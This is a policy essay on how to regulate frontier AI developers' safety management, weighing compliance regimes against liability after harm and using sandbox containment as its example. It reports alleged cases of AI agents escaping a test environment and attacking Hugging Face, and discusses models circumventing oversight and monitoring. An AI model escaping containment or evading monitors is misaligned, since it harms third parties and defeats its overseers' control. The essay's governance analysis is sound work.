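# Compliance regimes or enforcement after incidents: how to regulate AI developers' internal safety management

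## Two ways to regulate how AI developers manage safety

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, make most of their safety decisions out of public view, and many before a product exists. Staff decide which dangerous abilities to test for, how to contain a model during the tests, which colleagues may use it and when to stop. These people, procedures and decisions make up a developer's internal safety management, which governments have started to regulate. Most proposals take one of two approaches. Under a compliance regime, the developer has duties before any harm occurs, and the firm itself, a public supervisor or an outside auditor checks that it meets them. Under enforcement after incidents, the developer chooses its own precautions and faces lawsuits, penalties and orders after a failure. Other proposals would have outsiders write the standards and give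 a public authority the power to stop a model.

### How strictly to isolate a model

Suppose a developer wants to know how well an unreleased model can break into computer systems. It tests the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated so that the model can run programs without reaching anyone else's machines. The developer must decide how strict that isolation should be. A sandbox with no network connection is hard to escape, but it is awkward to work with and hides whatever the model could do with a connection. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's tighter containment also adds substantial overhead to training and maintaining its models.

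A detailed rule would specify in advance what a developer must do. For example, it might forbid running any model that scores above a set mark on a set hacking test on a machine with a route to the public internet. Compliance would then be a question of fact for the developer, and an inspector could check it by looking at the network. Biologists already work under something similar. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on how to write AI law, cites the American manual on laboratory biosafety, which lists containment measures for each level of biological danger, including where to put the sinks for handwashing. A detailed rule can fail when its drafters misjudge the danger. A developer could follow the internet rule exactly and still lose control of the model through an internal network that the drafters forgot.

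Under a principle, the law might require only that developers contain unreleased models as securely as the models' abilities warrant. The developer then has to work out what the model can do, list the ways it could get out, choose how to isolate it, and write a self-assessment explaining why that is enough. A supervisor has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, which takes much more expertise than checking for a network cable.

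The possibility of a lawsuit sets no standard for a sandbox in advance, although a cautious company will keep that possibility in mind. A court would examine the sandbox only after an escape. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* raises questions that a court may have to decide in such a case: whether the developer could have foreseen the escape, whether its safeguards and monitoring were adequate, whether it followed its own internal policies, and whether its public statements about safety were true. These are allegations, and OpenAI has yet to answer them at trial. They rest on laws against unfair or fraudulent business practices and public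 nuisances, which don't mention sandboxes.

A developer's paperwork therefore matters under both approaches. A self-assessment that a supervisor reads may later be used as evidence against the company, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep it vague.

### What internal safety management consists of

Safety management usually starts with capability tests, because nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that researchers have repeatedly found new capabilities in existing models by training them a little further, giving them tools or wording prompts differently, so a test may find nothing only because it was weak. Developers use the results to apply their safety frameworks, which are written policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according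 to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet that threshold.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from doing harm that it is able to do. For instance, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, though users keep finding ways around the refusals. Safeguards may be absent during testing. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. A developer can have an ordinary reason to do this, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. But the developer then has to rely on containment alone, meaning the sandbox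 and the network around it, to prevent harm.

Monitoring tells the developer whether its safeguards are holding. OpenAI's system, as eWeek describes it, combines classifiers that read the model's internal activity with automated investigators that follow its reasoning and tool use. The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. If OpenAI's staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process. This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. In a company without such a default, whether a run stops depends on who has the authority to halt work, and on whether a safety engineer can overrule the researcher whose experiment is running.

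Limits on staff use are easy to overlook, because a model that only employees can reach doesn't look released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and paused access. The company then built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more visibility into the model's work and more control over it, and restored limited internal access. Written policies vary in whether they cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

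### How specific the duty is, and when the state acts

Arguments about how to regulate AI developers' safety management often conflate two questions, one of which is how specific the duty is. Rules-based regulation specifies what a firm must or must not do, while principles-based regulation sets a result or standard and leaves the method to the firm. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Legislators decide what the speed limit requires when they draft it, whereas drivers under the broader duty must judge what speed is reasonable as they drive and learn later whether the police agree.

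There are many positions in between, and one regime can combine several of them. A statute could require containment in proportion to a model's abilities, an agency's regulations could forbid unmonitored internet access above some level of ability, and a standards body could publish the exact configuration. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to choose the level of detail separately for each requirement.

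Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan, document and run its own system for controlling risk. It is closely related to principles-based regulation, and some scholars treat the two as the same. In the sandbox case, a principle requires the developer to keep the model inside the sandbox, whereas a management-based duty requires it to have a containment plan and follow it. American states have leaned towards requiring plans. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California (SB 53), New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which notify an authority that a defined safety event has occurred.

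The other question is when the state acts. It may act before harm under a broad principle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs and later, as risks grow, submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe. The state may also act before harm under a precise rule. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. The state can also act after harm under either kind of duty.

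| | The state acts before harm | The state acts after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | A developer must show that a training run is acceptably safe before starting it (proposal) | California sues OpenAI under a general ban on unfair business practices |
| **Rule** | A developer must give the NSA access to a model for 30 days before release (bill) | An authority fines a developer whose model did damage after it skipped a prescribed capability test (hypothetical) |

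A person can favour principles and want the state to act early, or favour lawsuits and want them to enforce precise rules. People usually pair principles with supervision and lawsuits with harm, but neither pairing is logically necessary.

A review held before release can still come after harm, which the timing column does not show. The NSA review would take place when a developer is about to release a model, long after the developer has chosen its sandbox. A model that escapes during testing would do its damage before the review begins. A duty that applies to the training run, or to testing itself, would take effect early enough to cover the choice of sandbox.

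Schuett and colleagues sort enforcement by whether it punishes past violations or aims at future ones, but a past violation need not have hurt anybody. A supervisor could penalise a developer for a badly sealed sandbox even if no model ever escaped from it, just as a speed camera fines drivers who have hit nothing. That penalty belongs to a compliance regime, even though it punishes a past violation.

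Some measures fit more than one part of the table. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to build in a means of shutting a model down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use in certain emergencies. The duty to build the switch applies beforehand, while the order comes once something is going wrong. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), California wants the court to make OpenAI put monitoring systems and secure test environments in place. If the state succeeds, a lawsuit based on a broad standard and a past event will also create specific duties for the future.

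### Self-assessment, supervision and audit

Somebody has to check whether the developer meets its duty, whatever that duty is. In a self-assessment, the firm judges its own systems against the standard and documents the result. The most demanding form is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the sandbox, that would mean setting out each way the model might get out, the barrier on that route and the evidence that the barrier works. The people who write the safety case know the system better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants the test to go ahead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development gives firms a strong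 incentive to comply superficially, and that developers therefore need an internal audit function to check their own commitments. Such a team may well be useful, but its members are still employees, and its work remains part of the self-assessment.

Under supervision, a public authority examines a developer on an ongoing basis and can demand information and changes. A supervisor could ask for the sandbox's design, ask a month later about an odd entry in the logs, and tell the developer to close a connection. Because the relationship is open-ended, the supervisor can learn how the firm works, but the two can also grow comfortable with each other.

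An audit is narrower. An outside party measures the firm against a stated standard and reports what it finds. The auditor may find that the sandbox departs from the standard, but it cannot order a repair unless a law or contract allows it. The standard must also be precise. "Contain the model adequately" gives an auditor little to measure against, so under a regime of pure principles, auditors tend to check instead whether the firm followed its own plan, and a firm with a poor plan can pass that audit.

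### Who knows the risk and who bears the loss

All the checks are limited by information asymmetry, because the developer knows things about its models and its conduct that the regulator or auditor does not. It holds the test results, the logs and the messages in which staff discussed whether the sandbox was good enough. Disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection, all of which Anderljung and colleagues suggest, would give the regulator some of that knowledge. But these measures can't reveal what the developer itself doesn't know. If nobody has discovered that a model can find a flaw in the sandbox, even an honest and complete disclosure will leave it out.

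The other difficulty is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others bear part of the loss. The textbook case is the insured driver who parks carelessly. A developer with a loose sandbox gets the whole benefit of faster testing, while the firms that an escaped model attacks bear much of the damage. Invented figures show how this can reverse a developer's decision. Suppose strict isolation costs *C* = $10 million, loose isolation adds a probability *p* = 1% of an escape, and an escape causes a loss *L* = $5 billion, of which the developer bears a share *s* = 10%.

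- For everyone together, the expected loss from loose isolation is *p* × *L* = $50 million, so strict isolation is well worth $10 million.
- For the developer, the expected loss is *p* × *s* × *L* = $5 million, so strict isolation looks like a waste of money.

Liability is meant to correct this by raising *s*, though no court can collect more than the company owns. A compliance regime leaves *s* unchanged and constrains the developer's choice directly. In practice, the two difficulties make each other worse. A supervisor who relies on self-assessment must depend largely on the developer's estimate of *p*, and a developer that would rather not pay for strict isolation has a reason to underestimate it, perhaps without intending to deceive.

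### What marks a regulated profession

Law and medicine have long faced a similar problem. A client can seldom tell good legal advice from bad, and it is the patient who suffers from a surgeon's mistake. The usual answer has been to regulate the practitioners as a profession. They must pass examinations and, often, a character check before they may practise. They owe duties to their clients or the public that outrank an employer's instructions. A disciplinary body hears complaints and punishes misconduct, and a regulator or tribunal can take away a practitioner's licence. Banks are firms rather than professionals, but they also need permission to operate, which a supervisor can withdraw.

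Frontier AI development has few of these features. In the United States, a company needs no licence to train a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models before release, and MeriTalk notes that it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might become necessary but left open whether it was warranted or feasible yet. The closest thing to a power of removal is in a draft Senate bill, which would combine a general duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would apply to individual models, so a company whose model was blocked could still train another.

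AI development also lacks the personal accountability that comes with a professional licence. A junior lawyer told by a partner to hide a document could lose her own licence if she complies, and she can cite her professional duty if she refuses. An engineer whose manager wants a looser sandbox risks her job by refusing and, in most cases, has no licence at stake. A government would probably also be much more reluctant to close an AI developer than a regulator would be to strike off a lawyer. The lawyer's clients can find another among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the government may rely on their products or worry about foreign rivals.

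## The case for principles, self-assessment and supervision

To write detailed safety rules for frontier AI developers, a government would have to know which precautions work. Developers are still finding that out, and a rule based on this year's best guess may be useless by next year. Supporters of principles therefore want to let developers, who know the models best, choose their methods, with a supervisor who can reject inadequate ones. Schuett and colleagues develop this argument in detail, list its assumptions, and accept that anyone who disputes those assumptions might do better with rules.

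### How much detail a duty can bear

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers decide how specific to make each requirement by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far firms' incentives already match the public interest. The answers limit how detailed the requirement should be. If nobody knows how a harm comes about, a precise rule may miss the danger or make firms pay for protection they don't need.

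The paper argues that a law could already list the categories of information developers must report about their models, but that a duty to screen training data should stay general. Removing certain data can make a model safer, but researchers don't yet understand all the risks a dataset could pose, so a precise filter might do nothing or even cause harm.

Lawmakers also have to decide who writes the detailed rules. A legislature is usually the slowest to revise them. A regulator may lack expertise, and industry may dominate a standards body. The choice matters even when a standard is voluntary. In the European Union, for example, a firm that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law.

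Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin by imposing a broad duty, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, on only the few companies developing frontier AI. Regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how each developer met it. Regulators would need powers to demand information and enough discretion to correct bad practice. They might require a safety case before each deployment, and might even station some officials permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would also urgently need to build their own expertise, so that their staff could tell a good safety case from a bad one.

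### What the argument assumes

Most of the assumptions were easy to accept when Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024. The risks were changing quickly, nobody had settled on best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and much of the expertise sat in private companies. Developers had also invented many of the existing safety methods. For example, OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A broad duty rewards further invention, because a firm that finds a cheaper way to comply may use it. Schuett and colleagues also assume that a handful of very rich companies can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

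Schuett and colleagues accept that market pressure will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, but they admit that it is unclear whether such misaligned incentives favour rules or principles. A firm that profits from a loose sandbox will tend to read "adequate containment" generously, which might favour rules. But the same firm would also look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, as a stark example.

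Misaligned incentives are a clear reason for close oversight, so the recommendations are hard to separate. If a government adopts the broad duty but delays the supervision, developers will choose their own standard and nobody will be in a position to object.

The case also depends heavily on regulators being better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues think judging is significantly easier, and often it is. An inspector who couldn't design a sandbox may still spot a weak barrier in someone else's design. But omissions are harder to spot. If a developer's safety case omits an internal network through which a model could escape, the regulator has to think of that network unprompted, which takes much the same knowledge as writing a good rule. Schuett and colleagues suggest that independent experts could help, but the regulator would still have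 to know when to call them.

Britain illustrates how hard it may be to equip regulators with that knowledge. While the government was drafting an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed a principles-based law that would leave technical details to expert bodies and regulators. It noted that the government had allocated £10 million to start building existing regulators' capabilities, against £400 million for the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) until the end of the decade. Yet the paper recommended keeping the institute out of regulation so that developers would continue to trust it. The institute could still advise regulators and develop standards, but the body with the most money for expertise could not order developers to do anything.

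### Uncertainty and box-ticking

Schuett and colleagues concede that because a broad duty is uncertain, regulators may make arbitrary decisions, and firms may do too much or too little depending on their attitude to risk. A cautious developer might cancel a harmless experiment, while a bold one might run a dangerous experiment and plan to defend it later.

The legal scholar Julia Black wrote about the paradoxes of principles-based regulation in 2008, in an article that Schuett and colleagues cite. One such paradox could arise when developers want certainty and ask the supervisor what would count as compliance. The supervisor publishes guidance, the developers copy it into their self-assessments, and the broad duty soon works like a checklist. A principle can therefore produce the box-ticking usually associated with rules, and with less public scrutiny if officials write the guidance informally.

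Schuett and colleagues expect that the regime should become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. In the sandbox case, a supervisor who had read twenty containment plans might find that the good ones all shut off a particular kind of connection, and could then require everyone to do so. Detailed rules are dangerous if they come too early, before anyone knows whether the required measures work, which is why Schuett and colleagues warn against excessive detail even in voluntary standards.

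American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Regulators first set specific requirements for power plants, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and critics still found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shifted towards principles. But the American military had developed nuclear technology, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, which Schuett and colleagues consider an important difference between the two cases.

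### Why require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when requiring firms to plan works better than other kinds of regulation. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. The state can intervene at any of these stages by requiring a plan, prescribing a method or demanding a result. Which works best depends on how easily the government can measure the result and how similar the firms are.

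| | **The government can measure results cheaply** | **The government cannot measure results cheaply** |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and their methods are stable** | Prescribe a method or demand a result | Prescribe a method |
| **Firms differ or their methods keep changing** | Demand a result | Require a plan |

Meat safety shows how a required plan works. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which the trade called "poke and sniff", but they could not easily detect microbes that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to manage the hazards themselves:

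1. The plant draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage.
2. It finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as a cooking step, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature.
3. It decides how often to check each limit and what to do when a check fails.
4. It keeps records, which government inspectors may read.

The plant chooses the limits and doesn't need advance approval for its plan. But inspectors can take their own samples and can find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

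A containment plan for an AI model could follow the same steps, with network connections in place of cooking temperatures. It is harder to find an equivalent for the inspector's samples. Contaminated meat provides regular evidence that a plan is failing, whereas a developer whose models have never escaped may be careful or merely lucky. Chemical safety is a closer comparison here, because its worst accidents are also rare. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to reduce the risk and make sure that staff follow them. Drug makers and public wastewater plants have little equipment in common,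 so a single prescribed method would have suited few of them.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI in general belongs in the same corner of the table. They compare fixed rules to guardrails along a road, which only help if somebody knows where the road will go. For example, a ban on using race as a variable won't prevent discrimination if a model picks up the same pattern from postcodes, and it may stop developers from checking for the problem. They would rather have developers keep their systems on a leash, meaning a flexible management system with constant human oversight. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) classes almost all Western AI regulation so far as management-based.

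Part of Coglianese and Crum's argument applies poorly to frontier developers. They stress how much AI systems vary, with examples ranging from self-driving cars to social media and hiring software. But only a few companies build frontier models, and they resemble one another far more than a drug maker resembles a wastewater plant. The stronger reason for requiring plans is that methods keep changing, which Coglianese and Lazer also count as variety. Their theory implies that prescribing methods will become more attractive if those methods stabilize. Schuett and colleagues predict roughly the same thing through different reasoning.

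The leash approach also depends on human oversight. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

### Making the firm carry out its plan

Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out expensive plans unless the regulator designs the duty well. In their model, a firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *Cₚ*. By planning, the firm learns *M*, its net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. It then decides whether to carry out the plan. Its expected penalty (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) is *P₁* if it never plans and *P₂* if it plans but does not act.

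The firm carries out its plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*. When *M* is positive, the plan pays for itself, so no threat is needed to make the firm carry it out. But the firm can't know about the saving until it looks, so the government may still need to require planning. It can then rely on the firm to carry out the plan in its own interest. In the theory's most optimistic case, managers have to study a risk they would otherwise have ignored, and some of them find a cheap way to reduce it.

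The invented sandbox figures from the previous section give a less favorable result. Strict isolation cost the developer $10 million and saved it an expected $5 million, so *M* is −$5 million.

- The developer will carry out a plan for strict isolation only if *P₂* exceeds $5 million. If the supervisor has a one-in-five chance of catching a developer that ignores its plan, the fine has to be more than $25 million.
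- Suppose that planning costs $1 million. The developer would then rather have no plan at all unless *P₁* exceeds $6 million, which is the cost of planning plus the net cost of carrying out the plan.

The developer could also avoid both penalties by writing a plan that promises only loose isolation and following it fully. A penalty for breaking one's own plan can therefore discourage ambitious plans, unless a supervisor can reject weak ones.

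Some laws don't even require firms to follow their plans. One is Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, which Coglianese and Lazer describe. Firms must plan how to use fewer toxic substances, but the public can't see the plans. The hope is that planning alone will turn up improvements worth making. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can yield positive results, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Unreliable results would be hard to accept for frontier models, because a model that escapes could do so much damage.

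### Trust but verify

Principles also appeal to lawmakers who don't yet know what to require, because they can learn from self-assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, bases its defence of California's approach on this idea. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee faced the same dilemma when it analysed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Critics had argued that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation.

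The Carnegie report's answer is a law that produces evidence. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had already called this approach "trust but verify". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

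This is a good reply to the critics, because it makes the lack of evidence a reason to start with a modest law instead of none. Even mediocre self-assessments might show legislators which practices differ between companies and which questions nobody can answer. But the companies providing this evidence have an interest in what the next law contains. If they disclose selectively and nobody checks, that law will be based on a biased sample.

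Verification was the weak part of SB 53 when it passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law had no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That falls well short of the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues thought principles needed. California has since passed laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. In November 2026, the governor's recommendations went further and proposed that the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

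Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI. They say California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also leave some basic choices for the state to settle as it implements the law, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

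Another of their limits is a bigger problem for the whole approach. They say California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, after which capabilities might advance extremely fast. A policy of learning from evidence works only if lawmakers have time to read the evidence and act on it. If a year of progress took a month, the disclosures would describe models the companies had already replaced.

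The report also discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Both finished their work on it before moving. The moves show that developers, governments and outside checkers all recruit from the same small pool of experts, though they don't make the report's argument wrong.

### Whether AI can do the paperwork

All this planning, documenting and answering of questions costs money. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects figures from other fields. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and one estimate of the cost of complying with financial crime rules in the United States and Canada is $61 billion. These laws cover huge numbers of firms, so the figures are a poor guide to what a handful of AI developers would pay. A more relevant worry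 is that a start-up trying to join them would find the costs harder to bear than OpenAI does.

O'Keefe and Frazier reply that AI itself will do much of the compliance work. Future systems could test models, compile reports on the results, monitor for safety incidents and notify regulators, all at low cost. A legislature worried about acting too soon could add what they call an automatability trigger, which would bring a duty into force only once AI tools could largely automate compliance with it. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they offer the idea as a way to soften the choice between regulating too early and too late.

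It would reduce some costs more than others. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing a product to meet a standard. An AI system might write a containment plan for almost nothing, but strict isolation would still slow down the engineers working inside it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs will remain, and they expect larger ones than the law professor Paul Ohm, who predicts that the cost of compliance will fall close to zero.

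The trigger also fits frontier developers badly. It would delay a duty until AI systems had become good at testing models and monitoring for incidents, and systems that can do that work may already be capable enough to need supervision. Coglianese and Lazer expect planning to help mainly by making managers confront risks they would rather not study. A developer could lose that benefit if a model writes the self-assessment and nobody senior reads it closely. The company would then have a complete file but might understand its own sandbox no better than before.

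## The case for enforcement after harm

A supervisor has to judge a developer's precautions before anyone knows whether they will work. Supporters of enforcement after harm want to make developers pay when their precautions fail, which would spare officials most of that task. Their main tool is tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever harmed them. Governments can also seek penalties and court orders, as California has done against OpenAI.

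### What officials don't need to know

A developer that expects to pay if a model escapes its sandbox has a reason to act on everything it knows about the sandbox, including doubts it would leave out of a self-assessment. An engineer who suspects a flaw only has to convince her managers that it could cost the company money, and doesn't need an official to know about the flaw or understand it.

Firms that cause no harm also bear little cost. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers the extreme case where proper care removes a risk entirely. If the threat of lawsuits made every firm take that care, nobody would sue and the liability system would cost nothing to run. A regulator would still have to inspect all the firms. Careful firms would pay for their precautions under either system, but under liability they wouldn't also have to prove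 to officials that they had taken them.

When a case reaches court, the judge considers an incident that has already happened rather than a forecast. The parties can find out which safeguard failed and what staff had said about it beforehand. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this kind of inquiry can be more detailed than a regulator's check because only harm triggers it.

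How much a court has to determine depends on which liability rule it applies. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so the court only has to observe the harm. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than it should have, so the court also has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

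The claim that the state need not know the right precautions is fully true only of strict liability. A court deciding whether a sandbox was negligently built needs much the same expertise as a supervisor. The court has the advantage of knowing how the model got out, but that knowledge can also make an obscure flaw look obvious. Shavell notes that firms that expect courts to make mistakes may take too much care to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

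### Rules that come too early

Schuett and colleagues warned only against premature detail, but some sceptics doubt that a government regulator could keep up with the technology at all. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls a central regulator "suboptimal for reasons of both practicality and political economy".

Ball's best example is the threshold that decides which models a law covers. Several laws and bills defined frontier models by the models' own characteristics. Developers then began to produce "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training, and many of the thresholds would not have covered them even though they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, since ordinary models from small firms will eventually cross it. Liability for harm avoids this problem,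 because a victim can sue over the damage however the model was trained.

But Ball does not conclude that governments should wait for harm. He also finds shortcomings in tort liability and accepts that societies have "a legitimate interest in constraining the possibilities for catastrophic misuse". He would have private bodies certify developers in return for some protection from lawsuits. To stop thresholds going out of date, he would regulate companies instead of models, and include the models they use only internally. His example therefore counts against badly aimed rules more than against early duties in general, because a duty on each frontier company to contain whatever it builds would have covered reasoning models from the start.

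Waiting is also risky, which is the other half of the Carnegie report's "evidence dilemma". If the first serious accident is very large, the lesson may come too late to be much use.

### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when liability works better than regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The paper compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

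AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which counts in favour of liability. The same is true in Shavell's typical case for liability, where someone chops down a tree in his backyard and hits the neighbour's garage, since no authority could know much about that particular tree. But under liability, a developer that underestimates a danger will spend too little on preventing it, however large the threatened damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that overconfidence is common in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-funded start-ups.

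Shavell's model also makes regulation look less flexible than it has to be. His regulator can't tell firms apart, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. A supervisor that reads each developer's safety case could adjust its requirements for each one, which would give regulation some of the advantage that Shavell attributes to liability. Even a single standard does well in his model when firms pose similar risks, as the few frontier developers probably do.

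**Ability to pay.** A firm is "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Shavell gives hotel fires and collapsing dams as examples, and points out that even a large firm may be in this position. A frontier developer has much more money than a hotel, but a model that escaped could damage thousands of organisations at once. The developer's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because investors would probably pull out after a disaster. Trout adds that a firm may take less care if it expects the government to bail it out.

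**Escaping suit.** It is clear who damaged the neighbour's garage. Shavell contrasts this with a lung cancer that could come from a workplace, from X-rays or from natural causes, and with harms so dispersed that no single victim finds it worth going to court. AI accidents could be of either kind. A developer's own agents may leave logs that lead back to the company, but malware that a criminal wrote with a model's help is much harder to trace to a developer. Courts usually hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so if three companies' models are equally likely sources, none of the companies pays.

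**Administrative cost.** Liability has the advantage of costing nothing to administer until harm occurs, but cases are expensive once they begin. Shavell cites estimates that administering the system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Administrative cost matters less in regulating frontier AI than in regulating driving, because a supervisor would have only a handful of companies to watch and the possible losses are so large.

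Liability looks well suited to small, traceable harms caused by AI developers, but for the largest harms, developers look more like dam operators. Shavell thought that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways, and he did not treat regulation and liability as rivals. In a numerical example from 1983, each firm can cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell which firms are more dangerous. Under regulation alone, the best standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care.

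| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better on its own | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | Liability plus a $70 minimum standard |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | Liability plus a $76 minimum standard |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | The $86.12 standard, since liability makes no firm more careful |

Liability can therefore be weakened considerably and still work better than a uniform rule. When the two are used together, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it for fear of being sued.

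### When a precaution doesn't pay

The model rests on a simple formula. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending, *q* is the chance that the firm has to pay afterwards, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The last term is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets.

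Here is an invented example. A developer could spend $400 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Society would save an expected $500 million, so the precaution is worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on what it expects to pay:

- If it would certainly pay for the whole harm, it saves 1% × $50 billion = $500 million and takes the precaution.
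- If courts could reach only $20 billion of its assets, it saves 1% × $20 billion = $200 million and does not.
- If it could pay in full but has only a 70% chance of being held liable, it saves 1% × 70% × $50 billion = $350 million and again does not.
- If both problems apply, it saves only $140 million.

The last three cases are further examples of moral hazard. The developer would change its mind only if its expected payment after a disaster exceeded $40 billion. That would require more than $40 billion in assets a court could reach if a judgment were certain, or more than an 80% chance of a judgment if the developer could pay in full.

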